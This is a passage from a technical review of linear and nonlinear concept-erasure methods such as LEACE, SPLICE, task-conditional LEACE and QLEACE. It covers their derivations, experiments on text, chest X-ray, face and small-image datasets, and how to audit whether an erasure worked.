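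They then scrubbed syntax from every layer. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on the new sentences to almost zero. Removing it only for phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy much less on the indirect-object sentences, so the subnetwork must partly rely on something other than the grammatical rule. Removing the information about modified direct objects considerably raised accuracy on new sentences with modified subjects, especially for logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka took this to mean that the subnetwork had overfitted to the pattern in its training data. This is some of the best evidence that scrubbing can be specific, because simply damaging a network would be unlikely to make it more accurate.

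Their checks on the erasure are less convincing. A linear probe on the last encoder layer labelled every word of a sentence correctly in 0% of sentences for almost all settings, and in 9.7% at worst. A probe can get most words right and still fail this test, so per-word accuracy would have been more informative. To test whether the erasure removed other information, they trained a linear classifier to translate the content words one by one, a task that needs no syntax. Its accuracy fell by at most 6.8 points, from 88.0% to 81.2%. They warn that their results may not carry over to larger models.

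Other recent work uses LEACE on one layer at a time. *MANCE* (2026) tests erasers for three concepts on 13 families of language models, always at the middle layer. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model decisions, applies LEACE to averaged embeddings from three fine-tuned models, the most recent of which is Qwen2.5-1.5B. It does this only for a disease detection dataset, where a label of 0 really means that a symptom is absent.

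*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to the behavioural tests that Belrose and colleagues wanted, though it uses BERT and does not scrub. It erases negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) at each of the 12 layers separately, then uses five tasks to test whether only the intended abilities suffer. Eight of 11 checks came out as hoped. In one that did not, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a task about negated sentences from 59% to 45.7%, but averaged over the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly raised it.

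*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) applies LEACE and INLP to three language models and seven targets, and tests the results with newly trained probes. It generates no text after the erasure, so it can't show whether the models behave differently.

Scrubbing may not have spread partly because each family of models needs its own scrubbing code, according to the library's page, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*. The page lists only LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, the design behind Pythia, so anyone who wants to scrub a newer model has to write the layer-by-layer pass for it.

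## When the concept is correlated with the task

The LEACE formula depends only on the representation and the concept, not on the downstream task. This does little harm when concept and task are unrelated. In the biographies, though, professions differ in their share of women, so the directions that separate men from women also partly separate nurses from surgeons, and erasing gender weakens the profession signal. Two later erasers have closed formulas that include a task label, Y. SPLICE, from 2025, erases the concept and leaves the covariance between the representation and Y unchanged. Task-conditional LEACE, from November 2026, erases only the information about the concept that the representation contains among inputs with the same task label.

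Suppose the two coordinates of X are the labels themselves, so X = (Y, Z). Each label is 1 or −1 equally often, and they agree on 80% of inputs, so their correlation is 0.6. The table shows where each eraser moves the four possible points.

| (Y, Z) | Share of inputs | LEACE | SPLICE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | (0.4, 0) | (0.63, 0.38) | (1, 0.6) |
| (1, −1) | 10% | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.6) |
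| (−1, 1) | 10% | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5) | (−1, −0.6) |
| (−1, −1) | 40% | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.63, −0.38) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Mean squared edit | | 1.36 | 2.13 | 0.64 |

LEACE sends (y, z) to (y − 0.6z, 0). Setting the second coordinate to zero would not be enough, because the first also covaries with the concept through the task. Subtracting 0.6z removes that covariance but also lowers the first coordinate's covariance with the task from 1 to 0.64.

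We can calculate the loss beforehand from two least-squares probes, one that gives a prediction Ẑ of the concept and one that gives a prediction Ŷ of the task label Y. Let r be the correlation between Ẑ and Ŷ. After LEACE, the only linear scores left are those uncorrelated with Ẑ, so the best remaining prediction of Y is Ŷ minus its regression on Ẑ. When both labels are single numbers, the R² of a refitted regression for the task therefore falls by a fraction r², which is 36% in the example. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, call this kind of loss "interference". They measure it as the relative drop in a probe's score for one concept after LEACE removes another, which equals r² when the score uses squared error.

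### SPLICE keeps the task covariance

Holstege and colleagues add one constraint to the LEACE problem:

minimise E‖PX + b − X‖² over all P and b, subject to PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The preprint calls the method SPLICE. Holstege and colleagues renamed it SPLINCE for the NeurIPS 2025 version, and later papers use that name.

Covariances with one-hot labels determine how far each class mean lies from the overall mean, so the new constraint keeps every task-class mean in place, while the old one makes all the concept-class means equal. In the example, the inputs with Y = 1 have mean (1, 0.6) before and after SPLICE, but LEACE moves their mean to (0.64, 0).

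In whitened coordinates, the two constraints fix what the edit does to the concept directions, the columns of WΣ_XZ, and to the task directions, the columns of WΣ_XY. They say nothing about directions at right angles to both. Any change there would add to the mean squared edit without helping to meet either constraint, so the smallest edit makes none. The solution is

P = W⁺G(KᵀG)⁻¹KᵀW.

The columns of K are an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions orthogonal to every concept direction. The columns of G are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the task directions and all directions orthogonal to both the task and concept directions. To apply the formula, we whiten the point, move it parallel to the concept directions until it reaches the space that G spans, and unwhiten it. LEACE moves the point the same way but stops in the space that K spans, so the two projections have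 the same kernel and different ranges. With G = K, the formula reduces to LEACE's. As with LEACE, the best shift is b = μ − Pμ.

When the concept and the task are both single numbers, we can write the result in a form closer to LEACE's:

r(x) = x − Σ_XZ · e / Var(e), where e = Ẑ − κŶ.

Here κ is the coefficient from regressing Ẑ on Ŷ, with both predictions centred. LEACE subtracts a multiple of the same vector, Σ_XZ, but it sets the multiple with the whole prediction Ẑ. SPLICE uses only the part of Ẑ that is uncorrelated with the task prediction. Since that part has variance (1 − r²)Var(Ẑ),

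edit cost of SPLICE = edit cost of LEACE / (1 − r²).

If r is zero, SPLICE and LEACE are identical. Because r is measured between the whitened directions, SPLICE can differ from LEACE even if Σ_XZ and Σ_XY are at right angles in the original coordinates. SPLICE's mean squared edit is 1.6 times LEACE's at r = 0.6 and 5.3 times at r = 0.9. If the labels in the example had a correlation of 0.9, SPLICE would move the point (1, −1) to (10, 9), far from any input a frozen layer was trained on. At r = 1 the task and concept directions coincide and the problem has no solution, because P can't both keep a direction and send it to zero.

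### When the choice of range matters

SPLICE's advantage disappears if someone refits an unregularised linear classifier on the edited vectors. This follows from a theorem by Holstege and colleagues about projections with the same kernel, which also explained why LEACE and SAL performed alike in BERT after refitting. If A and B are two such projections, then Bx differs from x only by a vector in the kernel, which A sends to zero, so ABx = Ax. A linear score with weights θ on A's output therefore equals a linear score with weights Aᵀθ on B's output, and the same argument works with A and B swapped. Both classifiers are fitted over the same set of scores, so they make the same predictions if the loss has a unique minimum.

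In the example, with s = y − 0.6z, LEACE outputs s·(1, 0) and SPLICE outputs s·(1.56, 0.94). Both outputs contain only the number s, so neither LEACE's smaller edit nor SPLICE's extra constraint makes a difference to a classifier that can rescale and rotate its weights freely.

The equivalence fails when the size of the weights is penalized. Producing the same score takes weights only 55% as long on SPLICE's output as on LEACE's, so a squared penalty for using the task signal is 30% as large. In this example, a weaker penalty after LEACE would make up the difference. With hundreds of dimensions it can't do so completely, because SPLICE changes the size of the task direction relative to the others.

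A frozen layer can't adjust, so the range matters most there. For any frozen linear score, SPLICE keeps the difference between the task classes' average scores unchanged, since Cov(a·PX, Y) = a·Σ_XY for every weight vector a. Suppose a frozen layer predicts Y = 1 whenever the first coordinate is above 0.5, which correctly classifies every original input in the example. LEACE moves four out of five inputs with Y = 1 to 0.4, where the layer misclassifies them. SPLICE moves them to 0.63. But SPLICE preserves only averages, and it spreads out the points within each task class.

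### Experiments with SPLICE

Holstege and colleagues compared SPLICE with LEACE and SAL, the orthogonal eraser. One experiment used the biographies, with gender as the concept and a BERT fine-tuned to tell professors from everyone else. They resampled the training data to vary how often the professors were men, and tested on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. A second experiment used the same design to detect toxic user comments in English, German and French, with language as the concept. After each erasure they refitted a logistic regression with a squared penalty tuned on validation data. They measured accuracy overall and in the worst group, the combination of task and concept with the lowest accuracy.

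They expected SPLICE's lead to grow with the correlation, and they report that it improved fairness when the data were highly imbalanced. Their own theorem implies that any lead over LEACE on the same vectors comes from the regularisation penalty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* retrained penalised linear probes on chest X-ray embeddings after SPLICE and after LEACE. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.009 across three image models, even though the task and the concept were strongly associated. For refitted linear classifiers, SPLICE therefore seems worth trying mainly when heavy regularisation is unavoidable.

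The case for SPLICE is stronger in language models, whose last layer usually takes too much compute to retrain. Holstege and colleagues tested this setting by freezing the last layer. They report that SPLICE outperformed the other erasers on Winobias, a set of sentences that test whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, and that it removed stereotypes while keeping correlated factual information. A model may need to know that a particular word is grammatically feminine even after an eraser removes the association between nursing and women. However, SPLICE protects only the information that the experimenter chooses and labels beforehand, and a language model performs many tasks at once.

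### Guarding overall and guarding within each task class

SPLICE and LEACE both try to equalise the concept groups' means over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* argues that this is often the wrong goal. If a hospital shares embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs, and most patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, anyone who learns the diagnosis can guess who had a tube. The paper calls this imputation, and any useful release permits it. The hospital can still limit conditional leakage, meaning what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

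No eraser can achieve linear guardedness in both senses and keep a linear task signal, unless task and concept are unassociated. The proof is short. Number the task classes and the concept groups 0 and 1, and let p_z be the share of concept group z that belongs to task class 1. The association between task and concept is β = p₁ − p₀. Now take any linear score on the erased representation and suppose that the concept is guarded within each task class. The average score is then the same for both concept groups in task class 1, say g₁, and the same for both in task class 0, say g₀. Concept group z therefore has an overall average of

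g₀ + p_z(g₁ − g₀),

and the gap between the two groups is

β(g₁ − g₀).

The gap is the association β times the task signal. Guarding the concept overall requires the gap to be zero for every linear score, so either β is zero or every linear score has the same average in both task classes.

In the example's table, task-conditional LEACE maps every input to a point that depends only on Y, so the output reveals no more about Z than the task label does. The first coordinate still separates the task classes by 2, and with β = 0.6, the concept groups' averages differ by 1.2. LEACE removes that difference, but among the inputs with Y = 1 it puts those with Z = 1 at 0.4 and those with Z = −1 at 1.6, so anyone who knows the task label can recover the concept perfectly. SPLICE unavoidably has the same problem, with values of 0.63 and 2.5, because it is designed to keep the task signal.

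Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict. If the output is fully independent of the concept and β isn't zero, no score computed from it can both depend on the task and be independent of the concept within each task class. This is the known conflict between independence and separation in fair classification. Even with β = 0, an output that is independent of the concept overall can still depend on it within a task class. For example, if the task and the concept are independent fair coin flips and the output is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, the output alone gives no information about the concept, but the output and the task together determine it.

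The conflict also determines which inputs become harder to classify after overall erasure. A guarded linear score that still separates the task classes has to cancel the gap, usually by shifting one concept group relative to the other. In the example, the two common kinds of input, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), end up 0.8 apart, and the rare kinds 3.2 apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives the size of this effect for scores that are Gaussian with equal spread in every group. If Δ is the distance between the task classes within a concept group, in standard deviations, the AUROC for telling the common kinds apart falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the AUROC starts at 0.90 and the labels are associated as in the example, it falls to 0.70 for the common kinds and rises to 0.98 for the rare kinds, and the task AUROC over all pairs falls to about 0.77.

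Pont and Garth instead propose training a transformation that separates the unwanted concept from the task before an existing eraser runs. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points across their datasets and erasers, with about the same concept leakage. Unlike the closed-form erasers, the transformation needs an optimisation run. The concept can be easier to erase from its output, but the proof above applies to any representation, so the transformation can't provide both kinds of guardedness when β isn't zero.

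### Task-conditional LEACE

We can split the covariance that LEACE removes into a part from within the task classes and a part that runs through the task:

Σ_XZ = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between X and Z within task classes 0 and 1, q is the share of inputs in task class 1, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of each task class that have the concept, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the task-class means. LEACE removes the direction of this whole sum. Task-conditional LEACE removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the last term, which lies along the difference between the task classes:

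r(x) = x − W⁺Q_cW(x − μ),

where Q_c is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Wc₀ and Wc₁.

This is ordinary LEACE with an unusual label that has two columns, one per task class. For an input in task class k (0 or 1), column k holds Z − ρₖ and the other column holds 0. The covariance of X with column k is then cₖ times the share of inputs in class k, so standard LEACE code computes the eraser. Because this is ordinary LEACE, no affine eraser with the same guarantee makes a smaller edit.

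Fitting the eraser requires the concept and task labels for every example, but applying it requires neither. It removes up to two directions for a two-class concept, one more than LEACE. With more task classes it would need a column for each, so for a task with 28 professions it could remove 28 directions, many of them estimated from few examples.

### Chest X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (present in 3,196 images), and the concept was the presence of a chest tube (1,423 images). About 88% of the images with a tube also show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without one, so β is about 0.77. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Unless noted, the attacker predicting the tube was the better of a logistic regression and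 a small neural network.

| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

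LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC on the diagnosis by 0.176, and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Of LEACE's drop, 0.128 came from comparing patients with a tube to patients without one, close to the 0.146 that the Gaussian formula predicted from the original embeddings. After LEACE, the probe detected collapsed lungs less well in patients with a tube than in those without one, the reverse of the pattern before erasure. Neural networks' performance fell little under either eraser, since they could still use nonlinear traces of the diagnosis.

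LEACE gave up an extra 0.134 and in return protected against imputation. An attacker who had only the embedding did worse after LEACE, but one who knew the diagnosis did about equally well after either method. After LEACE, the AUROC for the tube was still 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall AUROC of 0.804 is therefore not reassuring, even though it is below the 0.886 that knowing the diagnosis alone would give.

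Much of that 0.771 comes from nonlinear information, which neither eraser is guaranteed to remove. Sampling error also adds to the leakage. To isolate the leakage that the proof predicts, the researchers removed this error by fitting the erasers on the embeddings to be released. A logistic regression still reached AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. The predicted leakage therefore occurs in these data but is modest. In the same setting, a neural network reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after the task-conditional version.

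Utility results were similar on two other image models, where task-conditional LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear loss. It leaked slightly more than LEACE within diagnoses, by 0.025 and 0.023, but both differences were within the 0.0785 margin that the researchers had set from the noise in their attack.

They also tested confound regression with the tube as the nuisance variable. This method is oracle LEACE apart from a constant shift, and it made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The neural network's AUROC for the tube in these patients rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The regression attributes part of the diagnosis's effect to the tube, so subtracting the estimated tube effect moves patients with a tube away from others with the same diagnosis.

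### Faces

The X-rays have only one pair of labels, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The paper tested 85 pairs of attributes on four image models, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. The association between the paired attributes ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

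After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label reached average AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.900, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. These figures mostly reflect the fact that LEACE removes only linear information, since a neural network without the task label did about as well. The linear attacker's results are more relevant to the choice between overall and conditional erasure. For CLIP, an image model trained on captions, logistic regression with the task label reached an AUROC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third.

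LEACE also reduced the performance of linear task probes more when the association was stronger. In the strongest third of pairs, comparisons across concept groups accounted for losses of 0.031 to 0.039, and task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss. In the weakest third, where there was almost no loss to recover, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the advantage of task-conditional LEACE did not pass the significance test the researchers had fixed in advance, after correction for twelve tests. This fits the theory, which predicts a benefit only under strong association, but it also means the evidence for a large practical gain rests mostly on one medical dataset.

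The formula for the loss due to erasure explained between 92% and 96% of the variation in the cross-group losses on these pairs, using only measurements taken beforehand.

### Choosing an eraser

The right goal depends on whether recipients may infer the concept from the task label. A hospital that openly shares diagnoses already lets people guess treatments from them, so task-conditional LEACE fits its needs. If the task label is itself confidential, or every group should receive the same average score, overall guardedness is the right goal, even though it removes task signal. The conditional goal is a closer match for a fairness criterion like the gap in true positive rates, which compares men and women within a profession. However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* didn't test it on the biographies, and equal average scores within a profession don't guarantee equal decisions.

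| Goal | Downstream model | Task label | Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard overall | Linear, refitted without a penalty | Known or not | LEACE, since SPLICE gives the same predictions |
| Guard overall | Frozen, or refitted with a strong penalty | Known when fitting | SPLICE if r is moderate, compared with LEACE on held-out data |
| Guard overall | Frozen, with many tasks | No single label | LEACE |
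| Guard within each task class | Any | Known when fitting | Task-conditional LEACE |

Two numbers that can be computed before any erasure help to decide how much this choice matters. The first is the association β, which comes from counting labels. If β is near zero, ordinary LEACE is simpler and loses almost nothing, unless an attacker who knows the task label is a concern. The second is the correlation r between the two least-squares predictions. It determines the share of the task's R² that overall erasure will remove and the factor by which SPLICE will enlarge the edit. At r = 0.9, overall erasure removes 81% of the R² and SPLICE enlarges the edit more than fivefold, so it may be better to change the goal of the erasure than to switch erasers.

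Task-conditional LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of task and concept, because it estimates one direction per task class. If one combination is rare, fitting the eraser on the embeddings to be released is safer.

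## Checking that the erasure worked

LEACE guarantees equal class means on the data used to fit it. An audit has to check whether the erasure also holds for new data, nonlinear probes, networks trained on the edited vectors, and the model's own behaviour. Each of these checks takes more work than the one before, and an eraser can pass one and fail the next.

### Probes on the fitting data

On the fitting data, a logistic probe trained to its optimum gives every edited vector the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that this holds by construction, so it isn't evidence about new data. The check can only catch bugs, and comparing the class means catches them without training a probe.

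An audit needs three sets of examples: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probes and one to test them. A probe trained on the fitting data learns a constant score, which has an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, so testing it on new data won't show whether sampling error has left the class means there far apart. All examples from one person should go into the same set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* split its face photographs by identity and its X-rays by patient.

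Rounding errors are the main bug to look for. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026), a linear probe trained by gradient descent scored about 0.51 on LEACE-erased features from ResNet-18, an image model. A ridge regression solved in closed form scored between 0.83 and 0.96 on the same features when both the eraser and the regression used 32-bit numbers. At every other precision tested, including 64-bit, the regression also scored about 0.51. The erased vectors don't vary in one direction, so a closed-form solution is sensitive to rounding there. Gradient descent barely moves the weight in that direction. The paper recommends fitting erasers in 64-bit precision and auditing them with a closed-form probe.

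### A linear probe on fresh data

Running the same probe on the unedited vectors first shows whether it can find the concept there. If it can't, its failure on the edited vectors isn't evidence that the erasure worked.

Plain accuracy is a poor score for uneven classes. If 10% of inputs have the concept, a probe can carry information about it and still predict "absent" every time, which gives the same 90% accuracy as a constant guess. AUROC and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, avoid this. Pont and Garth rescale balanced accuracy to 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 1.

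Scores also vary by chance. For a useless probe tested on n₁ examples with the concept and n₀ without it, the standard error of the AUROC is about

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)).

For a probe that performs at chance, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.013 with 1,000 test examples that have the concept and 1,000 that don't, so a result of 0.52 is compatible with no leakage. With 100 examples that have the concept and 10,000 that don't, the standard error is 0.029, and even 0.55 would be unremarkable.

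A score clearly above chance can come from sampling error, because the eraser was fitted to a finite sample. For example, the ResNet-18 eraser left an accuracy of 0.585 to 0.598 on held-out data even when fitted in 64-bit precision. The auditor should compare the score with what sampling error predicts for that number of dimensions and examples. If the score is much higher, the new data or their labels probably differ from those used for fitting. The auditor can check this by testing whether the difference between the class means of the unedited vectors points the same way in both sets.

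A pass means that one kind of probe, with a given amount of training data, didn't detect the concept. A threshold can still be accurate when the class means are equal, so the probe is worth repeating on vectors whose extreme values have been clipped. If the concept is associated with the task, the probe should also run separately within each task class. Pont and Garth did this and added a small neural network as a third probe. They found that low overall linear leakage did not generally mean low leakage within task classes. They claim to preserve the task better at equal linear leakage, not to remove the concept completely.

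### Why nonlinear probes succeed

Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 in the plus class and 3 or −3 in the minus class, with equal probability. Both classes have mean 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. But its square is 1 in the plus class and 9 in the minus class, and a small neural network can easily learn to tell the classes apart from this.

Real classes usually differ much less in any one direction, but a probe can combine small differences across many directions. If a coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in one class and 1.2 in the other, the best guess from that coordinate is right 54% of the time. With 100 such independent coordinates, the sum of their squares identifies the class about 90% of the time. This is why a linear probe can fail to detect a concept after linear erasure while a neural network predicts it from the same vectors almost as well as before.

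*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that after LEACE was applied to a vision model, the concept survived in the differences between the class covariances. A nonlinear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured both the leakage and how much useful information was lost in removing it. Their eraser, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the classes' entire distributions match, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The version in the table first removes the class means with an orthogonal form of LEACE. The data are BERT vectors of the biographies, and both accuracies were measured with small neural networks. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate.

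| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEACE barely reduced profession accuracy, but it hid almost no gender information from this probe. Bringing gender accuracy close to chance lowered profession accuracy by about 15 points. Two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, left gender accuracy at 58.8% and 56.4% but reduced profession accuracy to 55.6% and 51.4%, so LEOPARD at 150 dimensions offered a better tradeoff.

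The leakage after LEACE was nearly as large on their other datasets. For gender in 300-dimensional word vectors, a nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%, where chance is 50%. LEOPARD lowered it to 51.8% with 125 dimensions, but the vectors then matched human judgments of word similarity less well (a correlation of 0.64, down from 0.70). For the dialect of tweets, used as a stand-in for race, LEACE lowered the accuracy from 88.0% to 84.5%. LEOPARD lowered it to 57.2% but lost 5.6 points on predicting sentiment. FaRM did better on the tweets, lowering the accuracy to 53.7% and losing 1.9 points on sentiment.

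### Stronger erasers and how to compare them

Some of the accuracy lost to full erasure is unavoidable. If a vector is statistically independent of gender, a classifier that uses only that vector must assign professions to men and women in the same proportions. The real proportions differ, so it must make some errors. It is hard to tell how much of the 15-point loss is unavoidable, because better methods and better representations reduce it.

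*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* introduces Obliviator, which trains a series of small encoders, each of which reduces a kernel measure of dependence between the vectors and the concept. After erasure with Obliviator, the strongest of several nonlinear probes scored at chance on every dataset in the study. With the best competing method, the probe stayed 8 to 12 points above chance on vectors from a frozen BERT and 12 to 14 points above chance on vectors from a BERT fine-tuned for the task. The competing methods included INLP but not LEACE.

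Obliviator lost less task accuracy when it had the task labels and when the vectors came from newer models. For biographies encoded by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with profession labels available, the loss was mild even when gender could be predicted no better than chance. According to the study, this suggests that the trade-off between erasure and task accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily an inherent link between the labels. The trade-off also worsened as the data used for erasure became more skewed.

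*MANCE* compares erasers at equal damage, which is a sensible design for any audit. Each test pairs a concept to erase with a control concept to preserve, such as gender with profession, and an eraser counts only if the control probe loses no more than a set number of points. The 39 text settings cover 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts to erase, which are gender, sycophancy and safety. The best variant, MANCE++, applies LEACE, then removes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. It then repeatedly trains a small neural network to find the concept and moves each vector against it, in directions that resemble the natural variation around that vector.

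These results are for settings where the control loses at most three points. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, averaged over those settings.

| Eraser | Leakage, in points | Settings within budget | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| LEACE, then two covariance directions | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
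| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

Removing two more directions halved the leakage that LEACE left, which suggests that much of the remaining information is in the spreads of the classes. The leakage depended heavily on the concept. Linear erasers were enough for sycophancy, while gender was the hardest to remove without harming the control. On image vectors from CLIP, LEACE and the other high-coverage erasers left 4 to 7 points of leakage. MANCE++ took about eight minutes on a GPU to erase gender, while LEACE took seconds.

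The zero for MANCE++ is probably too good, for three reasons. First, the protocol has a single training split, so the final probe seems to learn from the same examples as the eraser, and a probe trained on freshly edited vectors might recover more. Second, the protocol picks the best round of an iterative eraser by its score on the test examples, which favours methods with many rounds. Third, a setting counts as "at chance" if it is within half a point of chance, although the standard error with 2,400 test examples is about one point. The comparison with Obliviator is even less reliable, because one table has Obliviator within the one-point budget in 13 settings and another has it there in all 39.

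d_model, a group that trains AI agents for research on model internals, had language-model agents invent erasers under fixed experimental constraints. In a 2026 post, it says the agents' algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally targeted edits. The post gives no figures, so these erasers can't be compared with LEOPARD or MANCE++.

None of these results is a guarantee of the kind that LEACE offers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods provide only limited guarantees. It proposes an encoder and decoder whose guarantee requires training to make the code independent of the concept and the decoder able to reconstruct the original vector from the code and the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an eraser that is provably perfect, but only if the vectors take finitely many values with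 a known distribution, which is difficult to estimate from few examples. A nonlinear probe at chance shows only that this probe failed, so it is worth trying probes of several sizes and kinds.

A nonlinear probe is expected to still recover the concept after LEACE, so its success doesn't mean the eraser is broken. But that success matters a great deal if other people will receive the edited vectors and can train any model they like on them.

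### Training a new network on erased data

A probe is usually small and trained on limited data. A harder test is to train a full network from scratch on the edited data and compare its learning speed with that of a network trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose did this with images, erasing the image class and then training networks to predict it.

Their motive was the distributional simplicity bias, the hypothesis that networks first learn from simple statistics of the data, such as means and covariances, and only later from more complicated ones. If that is right, removing the simple statistics should make learning harder.

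The researchers used three datasets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and LEACE has to remove only nine directions because there are ten classes. They trained plain feedforward networks and LeNets, an early convolutional design, on all three datasets. They also trained two modern architectures, Swin V2 and ConvNeXt V2, on CIFAR-10. They varied width and depth and averaged the results over five random seeds. The random crops and flips they added during training are linear, so these transformations could not restore the erased information.

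They measured difficulty with prequential minimum description length (MDL). They trained a network on increasing amounts of data, recorded the validation loss each time, and took the area under the loss curve. A network that needs more examples to reach a low loss has a higher MDL.

LEACE raised both the MDL and the final loss for every architecture and dataset, by amounts that varied little with width or depth. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 units did not help, with or without erasure. The researchers had scaled the learning rates so that results would carry over between widths, and they infer that LEACE would slow even infinitely wide networks. Removing the linear information made the classes harder to learn, but the networks still learned them, as we should expect when the rest of the image remains.

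### Why quadratic erasure can backfire

Quirke and Belrose also tested erasers that go one step beyond LEACE. They proved that no polynomial predictor of degree N beats the best constant predictor if all the classes have the same averages of products of up to N coordinates. This condition requires equal means for N = 1, and equal means and covariances for N = 2. The proof uses Jensen's inequality in the same way as for linear predictors, which works because the average of a polynomial over a class depends only on those averages.

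QLEACE, the quadratic version, meets this condition while changing the data as little as possible. It applies a separate affine map to each class, so that all classes end up with the same mean and the same covariance, which is a kind of average of the class covariances. In the example with values ±1 and ±3, the spreads are 1 and 3, and the common spread is 2. QLEACE doubles the values of the plus class and multiplies those of the minus class by two thirds. Every point becomes 2 or −2, which leaves no information about the class.

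The example works because the two classes have the same shape apart from their spread. When the shapes differ, QLEACE can leave traces of the label, as oracle LEACE can. Suppose a pixel lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and has mean 0.5 in both classes, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. QLEACE stretches the first class by a factor of 1.25 and shrinks the second to 0.83 of its spread. A white pixel becomes 1.125 in the first class and 0.917 in the second, so any value above 0.917 now identifies the first class. In the full image space, QLEACE slants and stretches the box of possible images differently for each class, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to tell the resulting boxes apart.

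In most feedforward networks, QLEACE slowed learning more than LEACE did. In Swin and ConvNeXt, it slowed the early epochs more than any other eraser, but after about 16 epochs the loss fell sharply and ended below that of networks trained on the unedited images. This is the backfiring that EleutherAI had observed with oracle LEACE. It also occurred in all the two- and three-layer feedforward networks on CIFARNet, so it doesn't require a sophisticated architecture.

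They tried two ways around the problem. ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE and then projects away the directions in which the class covariances differ most. It treats every image alike, so it can't backfire, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. The other method edits the images by gradient descent until the class means and covariances almost match, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. It doesn't produce an eraser that can be applied to new images. It never backfired in their experiments, but in principle it could, because its edits also depend on the labels.

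The table shows the MDL on CIFAR-10 for base-size networks, after the researchers rescaled each pixel to have mean zero and variance one.

| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

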